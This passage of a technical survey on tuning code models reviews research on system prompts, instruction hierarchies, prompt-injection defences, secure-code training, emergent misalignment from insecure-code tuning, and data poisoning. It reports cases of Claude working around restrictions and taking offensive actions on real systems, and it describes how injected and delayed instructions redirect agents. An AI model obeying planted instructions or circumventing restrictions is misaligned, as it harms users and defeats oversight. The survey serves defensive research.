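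Models did not make the easiest changes most reliably. With Python instructions given at the start, GPT-5 followed 90% of those about structure but only 55% of the cosmetic ones, such as those about naming and comments. This suggests that tuning data should include hard problems with small stylistic demands, and that developers should check that the answers both solve the problem and meet those demands. WizardCoder's method doesn't check for both.

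### Rules in the system prompt

Whoever deploys a model can also set rules in a system prompt, which comes before the user's request. For *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) wrote five system prompts of 21 to 117 tokens. The shortest only assigns the model the role of a skilled code generator. Each longer one adds a rule: match the given function signature, handle invalid inputs, reason privately before writing, and cover edge cases.

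They tested these prompts on GPT-OSS-20B and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, using 230 Java and 230 Python problems. The user's prompt contained no worked examples, three fixed ones, or three retrieved automatically for their similarity to the task. The table gives pass@1 for GPT-OSS-20B when it always chose the most probable token.

| Worked examples | Java, shortest → longest system prompt | Python, shortest → longest |
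|---|---|---|
| None | 39.57% → 40.00% | 20.87% → 16.96% |
| Three fixed | 14.35% → 29.57% | 22.17% → 22.17% |
| Three similar to the task | 26.09% → 39.57% | 20.87% → 20.00% |

Only the two large Java gains are statistically significant. With the shortest system prompt, adding the fixed examples made the model fail 58 of the 91 Java problems it could solve without them. With the longest system prompt, it solved 35 of those 58 despite the examples. The rule about function signatures alone raised the score from 14.35% to 20.43%, so the model may have been copying the form of the examples instead of the requested interface. Base models are similarly sensitive to examples in the prompt, and tuning evidently did not remove this sensitivity.

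These scores measure correctness, so they don't show whether the model handled invalid inputs when the system prompt required it. To learn to follow system prompts, a model needs training examples in which the right response depends on the system prompt. If every example in a dataset has the same system prompt, the model can predict the responses equally well without using it.

### Instructions that go against trained habits

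Tuning data also has its own conventions. People who write example answers usually comment their code, arrange advice in lists and answer every question correctly. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that require a model to go against eight such conventions. One asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or paragraph breaks. Another asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days, but its four options don't include the correct answer, 1,520, and a good response has to point this out.

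| Model | All types, English | Code without comments | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.66% | 82.93% | 56.67% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.72% | 83.74% | 60.00% |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67.16% | 80.08% | 29.63% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54.22% | 79.67% | 5.93% |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary tuned version | 40.28% | 85.37% | 34.81% |

Leaving out comments was among the easier requests, even for models that did badly elsewhere. Qwen3 did better overall when it reasoned before answering, but worse on both types of request shown here. The low scores on flawed questions matter more for programming, where a request may rest on a false assumption about the project. If every request in the tuning data has a direct answer, the model is given no examples of objecting. But Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't prove that tuning caused these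 failures.

Prohibitions can fail even when a model's output suggests compliance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues told models not to use the tests shown in the prompt, but the models benefited from them anyway. Phi-4's pass@1 was slightly higher with the ban (56.8%) than without it (54.7%). The ban also made little difference when the prompt showed only half the tests.

The ban on using the tests made Phi-4's code more similar to what it wrote without them, raising the similarity score from 50 to 64 out of 100, but the code passed the tests just as often. Perfect compliance may be impossible, since even a person can't unread a test that clarifies a vague description. Still, most tuning examples contain only text that helps with the answer, so they don't train a model to leave useful information unused.

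### Many sources in one stream of text

A coding agent receives instructions from its system prompt, the user's request, project rules in files such as `AGENTS.md`, code comments, and tool call results. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, divided only by the chat template's markers.

Ordinary tuning pairs don't teach the difference between an instruction and text that the model should only read. Even when an example includes input, as many of Code Alpaca's do, that input typically contains no competing request. The model can learn to follow any instruction in its context, because doing so produces the right response on such examples.

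*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents follow compatible rules from several sources. It ran eight models from late 2025 on 217 tasks in three scaffolds, with an average of 33 yes-or-no checks per task. The models passed 80% to 86% of the checks on average, but followed every rule in only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 the highest.

The violations must cluster in certain tasks, because if they were independent, a model that passed 86% of checks would complete fewer than 1% of tasks without a violation. In a follow-up experiment, telling GLM-4.6 which rules it had broken raised its share of fully compliant tasks from 21% to 38%. As in CodeAlignBench, the models could follow many of the rules they had initially broken.

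Another 32 tasks each contained one deliberate conflict, and the models weren't told which source should take priority. Depending on the model, they followed the system prompt over the project's documentation in 61% to 94% of cases, and the user's request over the documentation in 67% to 96%. Models varied in whether they favored the user or the system prompt, following the system prompt in 36% to 60% of cases. A company that relies on its system prompt to restrict users can't assume that a model will follow it over a user's conflicting request without specific training.

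Scaffolds can also change how much authority a text has. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes agents that save notes in project files and load them into the system prompt of later sessions. If an agent copies an untrusted sentence into such a note, that sentence can gain the authority of the system prompt in a later session.

### Instructions hidden in files

Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can try to instruct the agent. The text might be in a bug report, a code comment or a documentation page, and it may be hidden from people viewing the website. The agent receives this text along with the real request, and often has permission to change files or run commands. This attack, called prompt injection, happens while the model is in use, unlike data poisoning, which plants harmful behaviour during training.

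In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They confirmed 2,281 cases. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one for every 3.3 million items searched. Two thirds of the cases were messages that projects had left for their own agents. Some of the others restricted what agents could do or set the tone of an automated reviewer.

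To recognise an attack, a model needs information about where an instruction came from as well as its wording. An instruction to skip a check may be legitimate configuration when the project's owner writes it but an attack when a stranger does.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No attack succeeded after software removed the hidden comments. The scaffold also affects how often attacks succeed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports that when the task was to run a project's tests, planted text succeeded in 51.3% of attempts against GPT-5.4 in Codex but 11.8% in OpenCode.

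### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. Their training examples contained instructions from different sources, and the model learned to follow a lower-ranking instruction when it was compatible with the higher-ranking ones and to ignore it when it conflicted with them.

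Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express OpenAI's current policy as a procedure. It ranks the system message first, then the developer who builds an application, then the user, and tool results last. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy source i. Going down the ranking,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share at least one response; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

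Suppose the system message allows only Python's standard library, and the user asks for the longest-word function. The two are compatible, so the acceptable responses are functions that use only that library. If a file then tells the agent to use pandas, an outside library, the agent should ignore the file, because no acceptable response uses pandas.

Read literally, however, the procedure only resolves conflicts. If a sentence in the file asks for an unrelated action that doesn't conflict with anything the user said, the agent would carry it out. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter hierarchy in which tool results have no authority to give instructions.

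OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks, so that most failures would come from obeying the wrong source. In one task, a high-ranking message requires the output to be valid JSON. An attacker model then writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the current version of GPT-5-Mini break the rule, revising it after each failed attempt. A short program checks the response and sets the reward.

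A model could score well on many such tasks by refusing anything suspicious. The dataset therefore includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and a refusal counts as a failure. The trained model averaged 95% on tests for needless refusal when the dataset included these tasks, and 83% when it did not.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
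|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of resistance to conflicting instructions | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Share of chat comparisons won against o1 | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score was measured on a fixed set of attacks. People who could keep revising their attacks succeeded on about one task in nine, and an attacker model trained against the finished model gradually improved. The training also made ordinary chat answers slightly worse. None of the listed measures covers a coding agent working in a repository.

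Some newer methods change how developers construct the conflicts. For *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained had to reject only the conflicting part and still help with the rest. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses programs to produce the full response to each of two incompatible instructions, then makes a second example by swapping their system and user roles. If one instruction is to write in capitals and the other is to write in lower case, each response is preferred once and rejected once, so the model has to decide which instruction to follow by its source rather than its wording.

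### Marking data as data

The structured-query method, StruQ, also starts with the prompt format. Software puts untrusted text in a separate section between reserved markers and ensures that this text can't contain real markers. Training then teaches the model to follow only the instructions in the trusted section.

SecAlign adds preference training with DPO. A coding example might look like this:

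- **Trusted request:** Explain what this function does.
- **Untrusted data:** The `longest_word` function, with an added sentence asking for a translation into Java.
- **Preferred response:** An explanation of the function.
- **Rejected response:** A Java translation.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) found that small details of training examples can ruin a model. SecAlign's examples always put the added instruction, which the model was meant to ignore, at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's own. In one test, a user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty message.

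The team therefore put about half of the added instructions at the beginning of the data. This raised the share of harmless tasks completed on AgentDojo, a test of tool use, from 15.5% to 84.5%. They also replaced SecAlign's older answers with ones from the model they were about to train, so that it would learn which instruction to follow without copying another model's style.

| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Before | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
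|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Harmless web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Successful attacks, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks optimised against the model itself | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's zero on AgentDojo means little, because a model that completes 6% of its tasks rarely does anything an attacker could exploit. Meta-SecAlign's improvement on harmless AgentDojo tasks is also unusual, since three other models lost one to two points on them. The trained Llama model could still work with text that contained commands. When asked to reword an instruction without carrying it out, it succeeded in 78.9% of cases, up from 19.8% before training.

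The main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that an attacker who could optimise the text against the model still succeeded almost half the time. Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection is not solved. Delayed instructions can also defeat the training. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested planted instructions that take effect only after a later, harmless message from the user. Meta-SecAlign never followed them when they first appeared, but it followed them after the later message in 11.8% of cases. Its training examples had covered only single exchanges.

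Results on reasoning models are weaker so far. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applied SecAlign to Qwen3-8B, and attacks on three benchmarks still succeeded 21% to 57% of the time. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 80.4% to 75.6%. SecAlign's developers hadn't designed it for reasoning models.

Defensive training can also make a model too suspicious. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links such training to false refusals and poorer results on harmless inputs. One precaution is to include plenty of harmless data. The researchers who gave tool results no authority took the preference examples whose conflict wasn't in a tool result and added harmless tool results to 70% of them, so that the model wouldn't treat every tool result as an attack.

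These methods also depend on the software around the model to label each source correctly. That is difficult in a repository, where `AGENTS.md` may contain the team's real rules or a stranger's proposed change to them. If the software marks the file as data, the agent should ignore even the team's real rules, and if it marks the file as trusted, the training offers no protection against a malicious edit.

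### Restrictions that obstruct the task

Models also break rules even when no other source contradicts them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Extensive tuning had not made these models comply reliably.

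Anthropic assessed incidents during cybersecurity exercises and found that its models had acted on real systems while still trying to solve the exercises. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task. When Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm.

Training that rewards finished tasks may contribute to this behaviour, as it did when Qwen's model learned to download the real fix for a bug. Ranking instruction sources wouldn't solve that problem, because the model can already identify which instruction applies. It also needs training examples in which the right response to a restriction is to stop and report that the task can't be completed.

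## What secure and insecure code examples teach

People who ask for a program nearly always want it to be secure, but they rarely say so, and better instruction following doesn't help much with an unstated requirement. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) found that four leading tuned models, including OctoCoder, wrote secure code only about 60% of the time. Reminding the models about security in the prompt made little difference.

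Tuning is a convenient time to correct this because the dataset is small enough to inspect, and tuning again after changing it takes much less computation than pretraining. Tuning also comes close to release, so fewer later stages can undo its effects, although reinforcement learning now often follows it. Qwen, for example, filtered some of Qwen3-Coder-Next's tuning answers for security.

The main alternative to tuning is to ask for secure code in the prompt. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) compares the two approaches. Tuning improved security more consistently across models and programming languages and introduced fewer new weaknesses, but it cost more, and the best prompting technique often came close.

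### SafeCoder

He and colleagues' method, SafeCoder, trains a model on vulnerable programs and their fixes. They collected these pairs from GitHub in four steps:

1. They searched more than 145 million commits for messages with keywords linked to particular security flaws, and dropped commits that changed more than 40 lines or two files. About 150,000 remained.
2. They ran CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaws, on the project before and after each commit. They kept a commit if CodeQL found a certain kind of flaw before it and none after it. This left 1,211 samples.
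3. They thinned out two flaw types that dominated the data and cleaned the rest. The result was 465 samples, covering 23 types of flaws and six languages.
4. GPT-4 wrote an instruction for each pair that described what both versions do, without mentioning security.

Cleaning pretraining data this way would be difficult. In step 2, CodeQL could analyse only about 25,000 of the selected projects, mostly because the others had missing dependencies.

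Suppose the instruction is "Write a function that looks up a user by name." The two versions might differ in one line:

```python
# Vulnerable
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
# Fixed
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

In the vulnerable version, a visitor can change the query by entering database code as a name. The fixed version passes the name separately from the query, so the database treats it only as data.

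Training uses a different loss for each version:

L_fixed = − Σ mₜ log p(sₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

L_vulnerable = − Σ nₜ log(1 − p(vₜ | x, v₁, …, vₜ₋₁))

Here x is the instruction, and sₜ and vₜ are the tokens of the fixed and vulnerable versions. The masks mₜ and nₜ are 1 for tokens that matter to security and 0 elsewhere. The first loss is the ordinary tuning loss, restricted to those tokens. The second, called unlikelihood loss, penalises the model for giving probability to unsafe tokens. If the model gives an unsafe token a probability of 0.8, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and at a probability of 0.1 it falls to 0.11.

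He and colleagues added pairs from an earlier dataset, for a total of 1,268. A model trained only on these pairs would learn little about other requests, so they mixed in ordinary tuning data. For code models, this was about 33,000 examples from an open version of WizardCoder's data, and for general models it was 18,000 conversations. They trained on each example with the loss suited to its source.

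| Model | Secure programs: base → ordinary tuning → SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1: base → ordinary tuning → SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% → 62.9% → 92.1% | 14.9% → 20.4% → 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% → 68.3% → 93.0% | 21.2% → 30.7% → 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% → 66.6% → 91.2% | 28.6% → 36.8% → 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 67.1% → 69.9% → 90.9% | 51.2% → 48.3% → 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% → 59.2% → 89.2% | 13.4% → 13.3% → 11.8% |
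| Mistral-7B | 55.5% → 63.1% → 89.6% | 27.2% → 35.2% → 33.7% |

SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs by 21 to 30 percentage points over ordinary tuning. HumanEval scores fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points, and MBPP scores fell noticeably only for CodeLlama. He et al. describe this as security for free.

There are two reasons to doubt that description. The team used CodeQL both to select much of the training data and to evaluate the results, so a model could have learned to avoid what CodeQL detects. The team also measured security and correctness on different tasks, so the scores don't show how often a single program was both secure and correct.

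### Secure programs that no longer work

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested SafeCoder and three other methods by measuring security and functionality on the same tasks. On BigCodeBench's 1,140 Python tasks, the scanner CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs from Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder as secure, while two other scanners, Bandit and Bearer, rated 74.8% and 65.4% as secure. The team also checked a sample of another method's programs by hand and found 21 vulnerable ones, of which CodeQL had detected only 2.

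SafeCoder tuning also led models to write broken code for tasks they had previously solved with secure, working code. On these tasks, the tuned model's code was secure but no longer worked in 84% of cases for Mistral, 73% for CodeLlama and 21% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The team also examined 20 tasks on which DeepSeek-Coder had gone from insecure but working code to apparently secure but broken code. In 12, the model had left out the risky part, and in five others the scanners had missed a flaw.

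HumanEval's short exercises rarely involve files, databases or system commands, where most security flaws arise. That may be why He and colleagues found so little damage in their tests.

A second comparison had a similar result. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) scored each program by how well it worked, but counted the score only if the program was secure. The table gives averages over two security benchmarks and includes their own method, SecCoderX.

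| Model | Version | Secure | Working | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Developer's tuned version | 44.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| | SafeCoder | 50.0% | 30.9% | 17.2% |
| | SecCoderX | 49.0% | 41.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Developer's tuned version | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| | SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| | SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

SafeCoder raised CodeLlama's score on HumanEval+ from 26.0% to 34.9% but lowered Qwen's from 79.9% to 62.1%. Its security examples may not be the only cause of Qwen's drop. A likely reason for the different results is that the ordinary tuning data mixed into SafeCoder was better than what CodeLlama had trained on and worse than what Qwen had. A developer who tunes a strong model on security examples probably also needs equally strong general examples.

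### Later methods

SecCoderX uses reinforcement learning. A separate model checks each program for a particular kind of flaw, and the reward is

r = f + v + l + v · l · (1 + s)

Here f is 1 for correct formatting, and v is 2 if the checker finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length score l is 1 if the program is about as long as the one the original model wrote, and falls to −2 if it is much shorter or longer. The last term, s, measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1. At normal length, a secure program with s = 0.8 scores 7.6 and an insecure one scores 2. An empty program, though secure, scores −3. This removes the incentive to delete code, but calculating the reward still doesn't involve running the program.

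*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates training on the point where a flaw begins. For instance, a C program becomes vulnerable when it copies text with `strcpy`, which doesn't check the length, instead of `strncpy`. The method takes a secure program up to that point, lets the model continue, and uses preference training to favour the secure original over the model's version. CodeLlama-7B passed 75.8% of Python security tests after this training, compared with 57.0% after ordinary tuning on secure code. The method assumes that the model's version is worse, so it can train the model against a good alternative.

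Synthetic examples can help too. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) reports that tuning on machine-written security examples beat SafeCoder by 15.2% on CodeLlama-7B and 9.9% on Mistral-7B.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the most convincing results for coding agents in *SecureVibe*, because their benchmarks include both functional and security tests. They first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the less secure Qwen3.5-35B on tasks where both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for hidden security risks or test for them.

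The team then tuned Qwen on 1,648 examples. Besides ordinary and security-focused coding tasks, these included 95 examples of identifying risks before writing code and 110 of writing security tests. A mixture of similar size without these two kinds of example worked less well. Training on secure solutions alone made the agent better at completing tasks but did not reliably make its code more secure, presumably because a finished solution doesn't show how anyone noticed the risk.

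Further training followed, in one version with rewards from functional and security tests. In another, the model learned to match the predictions it made when it had hints about the flaw. The best gains over the original model were:

- 6.9 points on BaxBench, for web applications that worked and passed the security tests;
- 11.5 points on the same measure for flaw types in SusVibes that were absent from the training data;
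- 4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't test security.

The version with hints reduced the share of working programs on both validation benchmarks, so the conflict between security and function hasn't disappeared.

These gains may also look smaller beside a simple alternative, which is to generate several programs and keep the one that a ranker, based partly on a code analyser, scores highest. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) re-tested 66 techniques for improving code quality, including security, against this alternative on the model Gemma 4 31B. Only one technique clearly beat the alternative on the technique's main target, and that result could be chance. Security techniques reduced scanner warnings much more often than they raised the share of programs that were both secure and working.

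### Insecure answers to ordinary requests

SafeCoder trains on insecure code but penalises the model for assigning it high probability. Training a model to produce such code can have much wider effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, all answered with vulnerable programs whose flaws were neither requested nor mentioned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

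Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

The teaching dataset is the more informative comparison because its answers were also insecure, yet training on it had a different effect. This suggests that the harm from training on insecure code depends on the context. The vulnerable database query from earlier is a helpful and honest answer when the user wants an example to show students, but an incompetent or deceptive one when the user wants a working login page.

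A model therefore learns different things from the same answer depending on the request. Betley and colleagues suggested that training on the teaching dataset is harmless because a well-meaning assistant could have given the same answers.

Dubiński and colleagues have since found a weakness in this control. They put ordinary questions inside text about preparing class materials, similar to the training requests. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%. Stating a good purpose therefore prevents most of the effect, but the model can still learn to associate that kind of request with bad behaviour.

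### Rates by model

How often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in the original study depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 tuned on secure code completed an opening about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed their trust with "end the friendship", while the version tuned on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

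The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored than the secure one, in two training runs.

| Open model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
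| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | No effect | No effect |

GPT-4o again became less aligned after tuning on insecure code, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect consistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports the effect in large models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B).

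But the effect has no strict size threshold. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected clearly misaligned answers from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model tuned on the same kind of data. They used the open-ended questions from the original study, which may reveal the effect more readily than sentence completion does.

Tuning a model on wrong advice can also cause misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

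In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. The team also warns that rates depend on the judge model and its thresholds, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

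### The overtraining explanation

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved copies of each model during its about 40 training steps. For each run that became misaligned, they looked for the last copy that was not significantly less aligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, these copies had already learned 93% of the task. The figure was at least 90% in five of the seven runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

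OpenAI doesn't give customers access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of its usual value instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

The models went through the data only once, so they were "overtrained" only in a relative sense. The task they had nearly mastered was writing insecure code, so a model stopped early is polite in conversation but still writes vulnerable programs. The benefit of stopping early also doesn't always hold under adversarial prompts. The early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, although the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure counterpart.

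The timing is still useful to know because it gives developers who test a model repeatedly during tuning a reasonable chance of detecting broad misalignment as it begins and returning to an earlier copy.

### What good training leaves behind

Another possible remedy is to train on good examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a system prompt with instructions to format answers as Python strings, as in a coding task, 0.41% of answers were misaligned. That rate is still low, but it is ten times the rate without the prompt.

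Models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversation rarely gave misaligned answers to standard questions, but did so much more often with a coding system prompt. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the rate without the prompt stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With the prompt, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. When only 20% of the examples were insecure code, the rates with the prompt were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

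The effect also occurs outside code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none of the messages about being bored on a road trip.

Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn it as its normal conduct. Anthropic has used this to train its own models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well when tested without a system prompt, but harmless prompts, such as one describing it as a truth-seeking AI, brought misaligned answers back.

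Training on the model's own outputs reduced this problem. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false trivia answers and then tested with the original training prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when it had written the false answers itself, and 21.6% when another model had written them.

### Predicting the effect from the data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the harm spreads in a predictable way. Before any harmful tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity while it processed the training prompts and 822 test prompts. They then measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt:

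distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

Here a is the vector of activity for the test prompt, c is the average vector for the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The models had 14 to 32 billion parameters, and the data included insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice.

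This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the team reports the layer of each model where it was strongest. The relationship does fit the results of Dubiński and colleagues, whose models behaved worst on prompts that resembled the bad examples. It also helps explain why insecure code causes less misalignment in ordinary conversation than bad advice does. Ordinary questions look more like requests for advice than like coding tasks. When Li and colleagues changed the format of examples but kept their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as Python functions, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

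Tuning the model Olmo 3.1 on harmful medical advice changed its internal activity in much the same way as tuning it on harmful financial advice, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. These findings count against the popular explanation that harmful tuning switches the model to a general "evil persona", because such a switch should produce similar changes whichever dataset is used. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as still contested, partly because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

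Reddy and colleagues tried to trace the misalignment to single training examples. Each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how closely each one's gradient matched the gradients of the tuned model's harmful answers. For the Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. For the Qwen coding model that Betley and colleagues had released, this happened only 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

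Insecure examples push a model towards the harmful answers on average, but for Qwen the score is too weak to identify individual bad examples. The method also needs a sample of harmful answers to compare against, which in these tests came from a model that was already misaligned.

Similar scores can still help clean a large dataset. Reddy and colleagues scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a general tuning set, by how closely their gradients matched those of a collection of unsafe responses, and removed the top 20%. A standard attack on safety training succeeded up to 22% less often against models trained on the rest, and these models mostly kept their general ability. The removed examples looked harmless, and many were plain coding tasks or records of failed tool calls.

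### Ordinary flawed code in a tuning set

Most tuning sets unintentionally contain some insecure code, and the model will most likely learn to write similar code. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models learned this long before they showed any other problem, and a few later became misaligned.

It is much less clear that scattered mistakes would make a model broadly harmful. In the original dataset, every answer was insecure. Dubiński and colleagues still found some misalignment when insecure code made up only 5% of the data, but the other 95% was conversation. The model could therefore learn that only coding requests call for bad answers. In an ordinary code dataset, most answers to coding requests are sound, so a request for code doesn't predict a bad answer.

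The danger is greater when flaws are concentrated in one recognisable part of the data, such as a programming language, a library or one teacher model's outputs. An average over the whole dataset would hide this, so developers should check the security of each source separately. They should also ask the tuned model ordinary questions in the formats used in its training data, because a model that behaves well in plain conversation may still misbehave in those formats. An attacker could create such a concentration deliberately, using far fewer examples than it would take by accident.

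## Poisoned tuning data and its detection

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in training data. If the behaviour the examples teach appears only when the input contains a certain cue, such as an unusual phrase, researchers call it a backdoor. Developers rarely write all their tuning data themselves, so an attacker can plant them in several places.

### Who could plant examples

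*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes attackers who can only alter training data from those who control training and release a compromised model. The second group has more freedom because they can also change the loss function.

Public datasets are the most obvious route for altering tuning data, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosts more than 100,000 of them. Scraped code is another route. Yan, Arora and colleagues point out in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) that an attacker can publish repositories and inflate their popularity so that dataset builders include them. The filters used to select OctoCoder's commits, for example, checked messages, lengths and licences, none of which shows whether the new code is safe.

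People paid to write examples are another risk. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes human-written and open-source data as especially vulnerable to poisoning. A compromised teacher model could also pass harmful code to its student models.

Some dataset owners may alter their own data. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes altering a code dataset so that models trained on it without permission perform worse. With only 1% of the data altered, StarCoderBase did about as well after tuning as before. A developer who used such a dataset would waste the tuning run but wouldn't necessarily get a dangerous model.

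### When the cue is a kind of request

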